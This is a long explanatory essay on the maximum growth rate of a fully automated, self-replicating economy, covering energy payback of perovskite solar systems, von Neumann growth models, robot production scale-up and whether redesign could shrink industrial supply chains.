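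His figure for today's power sector is just 0.08 years, but it counts only electricity, and much of the energy that goes into today's steel and cement comes directly from fuel. In the electrified economy, all of that energy is supplied as electricity and is therefore counted. The gap between the two figures thus doesn't mean that solar farms take twenty times as much energy to build as gas plants.

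In Binder's model, making energy completely free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the economy still has to copy its steelworks and machine tools.

### How little energy could a power system take to build?

To have a shorter payback time, a power system must use materials that take less energy to make, or use less material. Thermodynamics limits the first option. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and separating the iron from the oxygen takes at least 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron in any furnace. This minimum, the Gibbs free energy of the reaction, is about 29 MJ per kilogram for aluminium. The best steelworks and smelters already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

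Other materials are further from their limits, but their energy use isn't necessarily easy to cut. Copper's theoretical minimum energy use is below zero because its ore contains sulphur that releases energy when it oxidizes. But producing a tonne of copper requires crushing about 200 tonnes of rock, which uses far more energy than the chemistry.

Using less material leaves much more room for improvement. An ordinary solar panel weighs more than 10 kg per square metre, mainly because its glass and frame have to survive outdoors for decades. In an interview with Forethought, Binder explained that a fast-growing economy, which has few old machines, would do better with cheap, disposable infrastructure.

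He therefore designed a solar panel to last one year. It is a plastic film about as thick as a human hair, which machines unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two half-micrometre-thick layers of perovskite, a class of light-absorbing crystals. One layer absorbs visible light and the other near-infrared. Each square metre of film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make.

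A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes that the panel converts 25% of this to electricity and that dirt, heat and wiring losses leave 80% of the result:

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts.

At 40 watts, the panel pays back its 4.1 MJ in 28 hours. The rest of the power system takes much longer:

| Part of a system with storage, 1,000 km from its users | Days to pay back |
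|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **10.4** |

Most of the energy needed to build the system goes into ordinary aluminium wire, steel towers and copper, so the new panels have a limited effect on the total. If the panels took ten times as much energy to make, the system would still generate the energy used to build it in about 26 days.

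Several parts of the design do not yet exist at the necessary scale:

- *Panels.* Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. Nobody makes them in bulk, and Binder needs large panels that reach about 25% and survive a year outdoors.
- *Batteries.* The design uses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Tests of one catalyst have lasted only hundreds of hours, and the design needs a year. Simpler catalysts would return about 50% of the stored energy instead of 55%, so this is a minor risk.
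- *Labour.* The design assumes plenty of robots to build the factories, put up the towers and lay the film.

### Counting the factories

The ten-day figure leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make the power system. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because a smelter spreads its embodied energy over decades of output. In an economy growing at rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so it has had much less time to repay its cost. Binder expresses this as

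T = T₀ + g × B,

where T₀ is the payback time without factories and B measures how much energy the factories contain. Growth cannot exceed 1/T, so the highest possible rate satisfies

B × g² + T₀ × g = 1.

For the system in the table, T₀ is 10.4 days and B is 154, which gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories increases the doubling time to 16 days.

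| Design | Payback without factories | Shortest doubling time, with factories | With processing and building delays too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its users, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Next to its users, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

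Binder finds that the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every shipment between plants takes up to twelve days.

The estimates of factory size are the weakest part of this calculation. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate the lightest plant that could do each of 36 jobs for a year. Most were between one and six times lighter than today's equivalents, but the delivery trucks were 19 times lighter because he assumed they would run around the clock. As a check, he repeated the calculation with factories as heavy as those in the US economy. This raised the doubling time from 13 days to 32, so even a large error in these estimates would leave growth much faster than today's solar farms allow.

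These limits come from energy alone. Binder thinks that mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow growth much, but that chips, robots and vehicles might, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

### Nights, clouds and furnaces

Some industrial plants have to run through the night, when solar panels produce no power. An aluminium smelter's molten bath freezes if the power is off for long. Other high-temperature plants can't be shut down every evening because they take too long to reheat. Binder allows one to two weeks to warm up a new one, since faster heating could crack its lining.

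The Solarex team's simulated factory had batteries and stored half-finished goods between production steps. When the batteries ran low, it shut down the last steps first and kept running the arc furnace that made the silicon. This reduces the number of batteries needed, but the steps that stop need more machines to produce the same amount. Binder's design without storage has the same problem. When built next to its users, it pays back in less than half the time of the version with batteries, but it doubles only slightly faster because its factories stand idle at night.

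Batteries can save energy overall when power is sent over long distances, because they let a transmission line carry it steadily. Without them, the line has to carry the midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much metal to deliver the same energy. At 1,000 km, making the extra metal takes more energy than making the batteries.

Binder's batteries hold about 12 hours of output, enough for a night but not for a week of cloud. Each megajoule of storage takes 3.8 MJ to build, so each extra day of storage would add up to 3.8 days to the energy payback time. A three-day reserve would roughly double the payback time, from 10 days to 22. The loop could instead connect solar fields in places with different weather, but that would take more transmission lines.

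The grid also needs some of the parts that are hardest for a replicating industry to make. Each hectare of panels has a converter that uses silicon switches to raise the voltage for transmission. A modern converter would use silicon carbide, but its crystals grow too slowly for an industry that doubles in weeks. Binder chose ordinary silicon instead, which requires a magnetic core 2.7 times heavier. The loop would still need a factory to make these switches, although they are much simpler than computer chips.

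### Fuel and scarce elements

Fossil fuels would make the early doublings easier. AI companies already rely on gas for data centres that cannot wait for a grid connection, and *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site generation. But fossil fuels cannot support many doublings. Known reserves contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon and would last about a century at the present rate of roughly 10 billion tonnes a year. If fuel use doubled five times, they would last about three years at the new rate. Burning them all would release roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as all the fossil fuel burned so far.

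Nuclear fission has no such emissions, and in principle a reactor could also generate as much energy as was used to build it within days or weeks. Binder sets it aside because reactors are large and take a long time to build. Wind and hydropower are too limited in scale for the growth he considers.

Expanding solar power would eventually run into shortages of certain elements. The table compares what Binder's system needs with known reserves, meaning deposits that are worth mining today. The world now uses roughly eighteen terawatts of energy.

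| Element | Needed for 18 terawatts (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | At most 0.19 | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 6.0 | 480 terawatts |
| Copper | 15.9 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |

If growth started from 18 terawatts, caesium would run out in less than two doublings, or about a month at Binder's fastest rate for a system 1,000 km away. Only the perovskite layers need caesium, and he expects a version without it to be possible. Seawater could supply more iodine at a higher cost.

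Copper is harder to avoid. Binder's figures suggest that it would become a limit before panels covered most of the Earth's land, although he writes that this would happen only afterwards. Covering all the land would provide about 6,000 terawatts, but known copper resources, including deposits not yet worth mining, would run out at about 1,700. Aluminium could replace some of the copper, as it already does in transmission lines.

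Because the panels wear out quickly, the loop would need to recycle them long before copper runs out. If worn-out panels were thrown away, just maintaining 18 terawatts would use up the known caesium reserves in about three years. Binder's payback times do not include the energy needed to collect and process old panels every year.

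## How fast could a fully automated industry double?

A self-copying economy has to double its smelters, machine shops, chip plants and robot factories along with its power system, and each of these needs products from the others. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which they can all grow together when the economy reinvests all its output in the best proportions.

### An economy with two industries

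Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Producing one unit of steel a year takes half a machine, installed and running. Producing one machine a year takes 0.4 of a machine and one unit of steel. To make x machines a year, the economy also needs x units of steel, so the number of machines it must have in place is

K = 0.5x + 0.4x = 0.9x.

If every new machine joins the stock, the stock grows at

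x / K = 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 a year,

and doubles in about seven and a half months. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth falls to 1.01. Out of every 90 machines, 50 work in steelworks and 40 in machine shops, and no other split can keep up such fast growth.

Von Neumann published the general version in 1937. As QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains, it allows any number of goods and processes, and is used to find the largest factor by which the output of every good can exceed the input. Von Neumann assumed only that each good in use is made by at least one process, which is a form of closure, and that every process uses something up. He proved that such an economy can grow with everything expanding at the same rate, and that the growth factor is then also an interest factor. An economy that can double in a year would therefore have an extremely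 high interest rate, which affects what is worth building.

### The same sum with 400 industries

Binder applied this idea to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using the 2017 input-output tables for 398 industries. If x is the list of what each industry produces in a year, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the equipment it wears out, and B the equipment it must have in place. Consumption and exports are zero. The variable g is the growth rate at which all the industries can expand together, and solving for it also gives the best proportions among them.

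Two extra industries replace the workers. The first makes robot bodies at $30,000 each. A robot that works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. The second runs data centres. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, it pays for itself in about 17 days. The article's estimate of about a week doesn't match its own figures.

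The table gives the growth rate per year for different levels of plant use.

| How much the plants run | Free labour | Robots and computers | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency utilization | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| All 168 hours of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

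At emergency utilization, the automated economy doubles in about ten and a half months. The cost of robots and computers makes little difference because they are only about 2% of what the economy produces in the main case. Construction and machinery together make up 37%, compared with 6% of the US economy now.

Computing is the less certain of these costs. Binder, who posts online as djbinder, relies on an estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. The last column covers only a tenfold increase in computing. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a lot, but expects the cost to fall quickly.

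### Mining, building and consuming

These rates assume that resources stay as easy to extract as they are now. Doubling the economy would take roughly as much copper as people have mined so far, from ore that is already much poorer than it was a century ago. Even so, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that poorer ores would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings, because mining metal uses a small share of the economy's equipment.

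Oil is a bigger problem, since quadrupling the economy's capital would largely exhaust the supply. If oil and gas fields needed five times as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage, which is too little to last a night, would reduce growth to 0.45, even at the costs projected for 2030.

Building time also slows growth. Suppose a stock of machines K would grow at rate k if new machines started work immediately, but each one takes a time τ to come into use. The machines that start work today are the ones the economy began making at time t − τ, when the stock was smaller, so

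dK/dt = k × K(t − τ).

If the stock grows steadily as e^(gt), this becomes

g = k × e^(−gτ).

With k = 0.8, a half-year delay reduces growth to about 0.59 a year, and a two-year delay reduces it to about 0.38. Delays matter more when the economy could otherwise grow faster. Doubling k to 1.6 raises growth by 65% with a half-year delay, but by only 44% with a two-year delay.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. The average delay is about half the construction time, because some materials arrive near the end of the work. Binder assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Structures and equipment each make up about half of the capital, so the overall average is three and a half months. With that delay, the formula above reduces a rate of 0.70 to 0.59, which matches the full model.

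Finally, people will want to consume some of what the economy makes. A standard economic formula for the best rate of growth is

g = (g* − ρ) / θ,

where g* is the maximum rate, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Binder's results fit values of about 0.1 for ρ and 1.5 for θ. The table adds each adjustment to the ones above it, at emergency utilization.

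| Adjustment | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Building takes time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The mining adjustment is meant to cover the switch away from fossil fuels, but it is much milder than Binder's own figure for solar power with batteries. With a starting value of 0.45 instead of 0.70, the same formulas give 0.40 after delays and 0.20 after consumption, which means a doubling time of about three and a half years.

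*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. A rate of 0.32, or 38% a year, meets this definition, but a rate of 0.20, or 22% a year, does not. Whether growth counts as explosive therefore depends on the assumptions about energy and consumption, although even 22% would be far faster than any modern economy has grown for long.

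### Starting from today's economy

A maximum growth rate applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, so it is not a forecast. Suppose the two-industry economy has 90 machines that cannot be moved once installed, and 80 make steel, mostly for cars and cans, while 10 make machines. The 10 machine-making machines can build only 25 more a year, so the stock grows at 28% a year at first instead of 111%.

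The best plan is to put every new machine into machine-building, which then grows at a rate of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 per year. After about nine months, 64 machines make machines and the two industries are in balance. The first doubling of the whole stock takes 11 months, and the next takes seven and a half. This is an example of a general result that economists call the turnpike theorem. Whatever a planner eventually wants to make, the best long-term plan is to bring the economy to its fastest-growing proportions, stay there, and switch to the desired product near the end.

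The United States is unbalanced in a similar way, with many shops and houses but relatively few machine-tool factories. Binder simulated the change using 71 groups of industries and required consumption to stay at least at its present level. Machinery and metals could double within months because they start so small. Electricity, the slowest of the important industries, took 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again, with half of output going into investment and a half-year building delay. Converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses saved a few months at most, since houses are poorly suited to making steel and most other capital is already being used to supply consumers.

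A slow start would delay growth relatively little. In a simpler version of the model, if investors put 13% of US output into a separate automated economy each year, total output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would take about twelve, because the automated economy would need only about seven more doublings to make up the 130-fold difference.

These simulations begin when AI and robots can already do every job. They also assume an ideal planner, so growth could easily be slower, especially in the early years.

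### How fast can factories make robots?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, starts from the robots that companies make now.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
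| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth, because doubling a few thousand robots is easier than doubling a few million. Most buyers so far have also wanted humanoids for research or publicity rather than useful work.

To study what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, Denain and Rivière compared yearly production growth before and after earlier surges in demand.

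| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

At the wartime rate, US tank production doubled in less than six months, but tank makers could take over car factories, along with their workers and suppliers. An industry that has already converted all the factories it can use has to build new ones to keep growing. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing, even with urgent demand and government money.

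Denain and Rivière found that the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases they consider most comparable. Applied to robots, this range suggests that production of four-legged robots could double every five to eight months, and production of arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. The range of factors excludes the extremes in the table, which were about 1.2 for drones and more than 4 for rubber.

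Building new factories delays the start. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Elsewhere a new plant usually takes two years or more, though converting a car factory can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

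The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal reducers, another type, give the same limit. That limit is about 30 times the present production of humanoids, but only if no other industry gets any reducers. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, though, because they need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms.

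If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume ordinary people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots, the main source of growth in Binder's model. Their estimate therefore describes the first few years, when there are too few capable robots to help much. It also covers only robot production, and a closed loop would have to expand its mines and power stations too.

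### Cheaper ways to build

Binder calculated his rate of 0.79 a year by assuming that factories keep using the methods of 2017, which suit an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates. He then estimated how much faster an automated economy could grow with other methods that already exist or were used in the past. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

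Some of the gain comes from removing things that only people need, such as a mine's offices, payroll department and driver's cabs. If building delays match the shortest that industry has achieved so far, this raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Binder considers it the most reliable of his changes.

He also brings average factories closer to the best ones and replaces durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, like his one-year solar panels. Finally, he lets factories use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computers would cost only about 8% as much as the workers they replace. Together these changes give about 1.3 a year.

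Older production methods provide a more direct test of whether industry could use less machinery. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne. Binder let his model choose among production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, with robots doing the work. Combined with most of the other changes, this raised growth to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year.

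The higher figures are much less certain than the original 0.79. Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 industries across the decades, and a tonne of 1947 steel might not be good enough for a modern robot. The AI model Claude estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made, but had no measurements to support the numbers. Binder also did not repeat his fuel-depletion calculation for these methods. Solar farms like today's would limit growth to about 0.64 a year on their own, so a four-month doubling time would need fossil fuel or a much cheaper power system.

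### Could growth keep speeding up?

So far the technology has stayed fixed. Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought in 2025, describe an "industrial explosion" in which better technology keeps shortening the doubling time. They divide it into three stages:

- *AI-directed human labour.* AI systems guide workers through cameras and headsets and reorganize firms. Better workers contribute a factor of about 2, better organization about 3, and office workers moving to manual jobs about 2, for a one-off gain of roughly 10 times.
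- *Autonomous robot factories.* Robots replace the workers, and the number of robots doubles in about a year at first.
- *Nanotechnology.* Very small machines build things much faster, with doubling times of days or weeks at the limit.

The estimate of a year rests on two rough calculations. US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster. The estimate is probably optimistic because it leaves out power stations, which need much more capital for each dollar of output.

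Their other calculation starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human planning. Both methods and Binder's tables give similar answers, which is reassuring, but all three depend on today's prices and on the assumption that robots can do everything workers do.

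To estimate how growth would accelerate, Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry makes more of a product. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, starting at a year each. The next three take half a year each, the three after that a quarter, and so on. The total time is

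3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years,

by which point the number of robots would be infinite. Something must obviously stop this earlier, and the question is what.

Davidson and Hadshar base their limit on how fast animal populations grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar argue that complex machines might eventually double as quickly. They also check whether the Earth would run out of energy first. 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10¹⁴ humanoids at 100 watts each, a billion times more than people have built. Extending the experience curves that far gives doubling times of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case, and less than a second in the fastest case. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust the curves over such a long range.

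The curves also describe individual products, while a loop grows only as fast as its slowest essential part. If robots became a thousand times cheaper but furnaces did not, the furnaces would limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this uncertainty. Neither the comparison with fruit flies nor the experience curves show how to build a steelworks that copies itself in a week. Davidson discusses the case for weekly doublings further with the philosopher Will MacAskill in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

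### What averages can hide

Chip production is the most obvious candidate for a slow part of the loop. A commenter on Binder's first article suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to growth. Binder replied that chip plants are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy can make up for long construction times by building more plants in advance. But he admitted that he had not looked closely, and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector.

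His reply works if the chip industry's own suppliers can also expand. Suppose a new chip plant takes two years to start production. In an economy growing at 0.59 a year, demand more than triples in that time, so builders must start enough plants to meet over three times today's demand. The most advanced of those plants all need ASML's lithography machines. An input-output table can include what these machines cost but not how long it takes to train another company to make them. The economy could use older kinds of chip instead, but it would need more chips and more power for the same computing.

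The calculated growth rate does not depend on prices if each row of the table contains one product with one price. This matters because the tables record dollars instead of tonnes and kilowatt-hours, and prices would change enormously in an automated economy. In the two-industry example, let a unit of steel cost $2 and a machine $10. Making 100 machines a year then requires $900 of existing machines and adds $1,000 of new ones, so growth is still 1,000 / 900 = 1.11, as it would be at any other prices.

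The growth estimate can be wrong when a row of the table combines different products, such as cheap pumps and expensive lithography machines. When Binder reduced the number of industries from 398 to 71, the estimated growth rate fell from 0.79 to 0.71, so grouping products made growth look slower. That is mildly encouraging, but the test cannot detect a bottleneck hidden within a single row of the 398-industry table.

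### Workers, permits and customers

Some tasks, such as difficult repairs, may be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and he expects AI to have learned that task by then. A 20-fold increase is only a little over four doublings, so the argument depends on automating the remaining tasks within a few years. It also assumes that workers from other jobs can do those tasks until then. A former office worker could soon learn to plug in cables by following an AI system's instructions, but learning to repair a lithography machine might take years of practice.

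Governments could also forbid or slow the expansion. Binder thinks regulation would slow it but a permanent halt would be very difficult, because a country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer and better armed than one that did not. He argues in Forethought's July 2026 interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that such competition makes restraint unstable. If two countries start equal and can grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the industry of the second after two years.

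How much a permit slows growth depends on when the wait happens. A company can apply years in advance, at little cost, while its machines do other work. But waiting for approval after a plant is finished slows growth as much as taking that much longer to build it. Binder's fastest building times exclude all regulatory delays, so they are more a measure of what is physically possible than a prediction.

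Demand for manufactured goods may not keep up with output, because people want a mixture of things and nobody needs a new car every day. If manufactured goods became 99% cheaper and people bought ten times as many, they would spend 90% less on them. Most spending would shift to things that are still scarce, such as live concerts or human babysitters, and GDP might grow quite slowly even while factories multiplied.

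Binder avoids part of this objection by measuring physical output instead of GDP. He also points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But tenfold growth takes only about three and a half doublings. Growth well beyond that would need some other purpose, such as construction in space, enormous computing projects or an arms race, which is sadly plausible. We can't infer from the maximum growth rate how long anyone would want to continue.

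### Is it likely?

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which cites the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder describes a widely cited Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, and objects that it essentially assumes AI will stay as it was in 2023. That assumption has already failed, because AI has advanced a great deal since then. The estimate still addresses the reasonable question of what limited AI tools would do for an economy that still relies on people, whereas Binder asks what would happen if machines replaced all the workers.

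Saving, regulation and demand are economic matters that can affect growth even under full automation. In Binder's own summary, consumption alone lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year. He therefore goes too far when he concludes that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

History offers evidence both for and against a sudden acceleration in growth. Davidson notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which makes an acceleration look unlikely. Over the past 10,000 years, however, the growth of total world output has accelerated a lot. One explanation is that for most of that time richer societies had more children, who produced more goods and ideas. This stopped when families in rich countries became smaller. With robots, an economy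 could again turn extra output into extra workers.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum repost of Binder's interview, Grilo (2026) comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because Binder's tables show that an economy with free or cheap machine labour has enough physical capacity to double in a year or two. Whether and when machines will be able to do all the work depends on progress in AI and robotics, and a table of what American firms bought in 2017 contains no information about that progress.

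## Could much better design shrink the supply web?

Records of what American firms bought in 2017 also cannot show what a closed loop designed from scratch would need. Companies chose today's materials and machines mostly to serve consumers, when trade was cheap and workers were expensive, and had little reason to limit the number of suppliers. A designer who cared only about closure might need far fewer materials, parts and plants, and one much more capable than any person might need fewer still.

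People who write about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, make several arguments of this kind. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a superintelligence would begin with human factories. It would use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it was self-sufficient. The argument is that humans, who aren't that smart, built a technological civilization from nothing. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* reasons from fast-breeding organisms, as Davidson and Hadshar do, and suggests that a machine economy might copy all its components every few months or faster.

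In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand its own industry without any human work. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years.

None of these arguments includes a list of the plants such an industry would contain. The human precedent took thousands of years and produced an industrial base as large as the world economy, so the case for a much smaller base has to rest on particular simplifications.

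### What could a designer leave out?

Consumer goods are the easiest thing to drop, but dropping them shrinks the supply web less than one might expect. A loop that stopped making pianos could close the piano factories, but it would still need the mill that draws the steel wire for piano strings, because springs use the same wire. Dropping consumer goods also frees factories for other work. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines AI converting car factories to make robots.

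Standard parts shorten the list further. Suppose a loop needs motors of every power from one watt to a million watts. If each size is twice as powerful as the last, 21 sizes cover the range. A machine that needs a power between two sizes gets the larger motor. If needs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average motor is then 1.44 times as powerful as necessary. With tenfold steps, seven sizes are enough, but the average motor is 3.9 times as powerful as necessary. Screws are easier to standardize, and the Autofac's designer thinks four sizes would be enough. But standardizing shrinks the parts catalogue more than the supply web, because a factory that makes one size of motor needs the same wire, steel and insulation as a factory that makes 21.

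Replacing a scarce element with a common one can remove whole industries from the loop. If aluminium replaced copper everywhere, the loop would need no copper mines or smelters. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that motors and transformers would be about 1.3 times larger and heavier for the same output, which most industrial users could accept. Ellery's list of lunar materials takes substitution much further, with a greater loss of performance. A substitute can also add requirements. Sodium conducts slightly more electricity than aluminium for the energy it takes to make, and power companies used sodium cables in the 1960s, but it melts easily and reacts with water, so each cable needs a jacket.

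A less efficient machine is sometimes easier to copy because it uses less material. The iron-air batteries in Binder's solar power system return only about 55% of the energy put into them, while lead-acid and lithium-ion batteries return 85–90%. But according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, lead-acid and lithium-ion batteries use roughly ten times as much material per unit of energy stored.

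Cheap robot labour could replace a lot of specialized equipment. In one calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, using more labour lets half of all industries cut their equipment per unit of output by more than half. Binder warns against taking the results too seriously, because the calculation extrapolates from small changes in wages to a near-total collapse in the cost of labour. Lee suggests adapting the machines to the robots, with bigger knobs for clumsy hands. But using more robots increases demand for chips and gearboxes, which have some of the most difficult supply chains.

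Binder's power system combines several of these methods, but making it still takes 36 processes, from smelting aluminium to baking a catalyst for the batteries. Each process needs a plant with its own machines. That is a short list by the standards of modern industry, but it covers only one product.

### Growing things instead of making them

Growing part of the industrial base would shrink the supply web most, because organisms need no smelters or machine shops. Timber can already replace some steel and concrete. One idea is to breed animals to build mines and factories. In one version, the first animals are very small, because small animals breed fastest. They would multiply for some weeks, then merge and rebuild their bodies into large working animals, a little like a caterpillar becoming a butterfly.

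No known organism can do this, and nobody knows how to design one that could. Cotra thinks it plausible that superintelligent AI, directing people and robots in laboratories, would produce small, partly biological machines before ordinary robots became good enough. Lee replies that such a different technology might take decades to develop.

Sunlight also limits growth, however fast an organism can breed. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions. But crops typically store only around 1% of the 200 watts that a sunny square metre receives on average, enough for about 10 grams of dry matter a day. At that rate, a field that already carries a kilogram of plants per square metre would take 100 days to double it. Binder's solar film would deliver 40 watts from the same area, twenty times as much as the plants store.

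Algae also cannot hold a large solid shape or carry energy over long distances, so Binder concludes that nothing like them could power a real economy. Organisms therefore look more promising as sources of particular materials than as a replacement for the whole loop.

The extreme case is molecular manufacturing, or building things with atomic precision, which is the last stage of the industrial explosion Forethought describes. Binder leaves it out of his main estimates as speculative, but notes that physical limits would still apply. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need weeks to double. If it did everything locally, energy requirements alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

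### What do simpler machines cost?

The main objection is that most specialized inputs exist because they save resources. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, one of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines costs $225 million and can produce more than $650 million worth of finished wafers a year, although the wafers have many other costs. A factory that gave up such a machine would need more of other resources to make the same chips.

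This objection is only partly right, because companies judge savings at today's prices. Once labour is cheap, a machine that saves equipment or energy is still worth having, but one that mainly saves labour may not be worth copying, which is why older production methods do well in Binder's model. Established firms may also have missed simpler designs. SemiAnalysis says chipmakers have little incentive to change course while their present tools earn so much, and describes a startup, Substrate, that is trying to print chips with X-rays at much lower cost.

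Better design could even increase the number of kinds of machine. *Toward deep automation* describes a hypothetical product that takes 1,000 separate motions to make. A factory could have 1,000 general-purpose robots each make whole products, or it could pass each product down a line of 1,000 simple devices that make one motion each. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line makes 1,000 times as much per dollar of equipment. Designing all those devices is expensive now, but AI could make it cheap.

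However, a small loop could seldom use such a line. If a robot takes one second per motion, the line makes ten products a second, or about 315 million a year. That output might suit screws but would be too high for lathes. The devices could also share a few kinds of motor, bearing and steel, so a loop could contain thousands of machine designs and still have a fairly short list of materials.

Suppose that simplification triples the capital needed for each unit of output. An economy that would have grown at 0.8 a year then grows at

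0.8 / 3 = 0.27 a year,

and takes 2.6 years to double instead of about ten months. This assumes that wear also falls by two-thirds, because the simpler machines last longer. If a tenth of the equipment still wears out every year, the result is worse.

| Capital per unit of output | Doubling time if wear falls too | Doubling time if a tenth wears out each year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 months | 10 months |
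| 2 times | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
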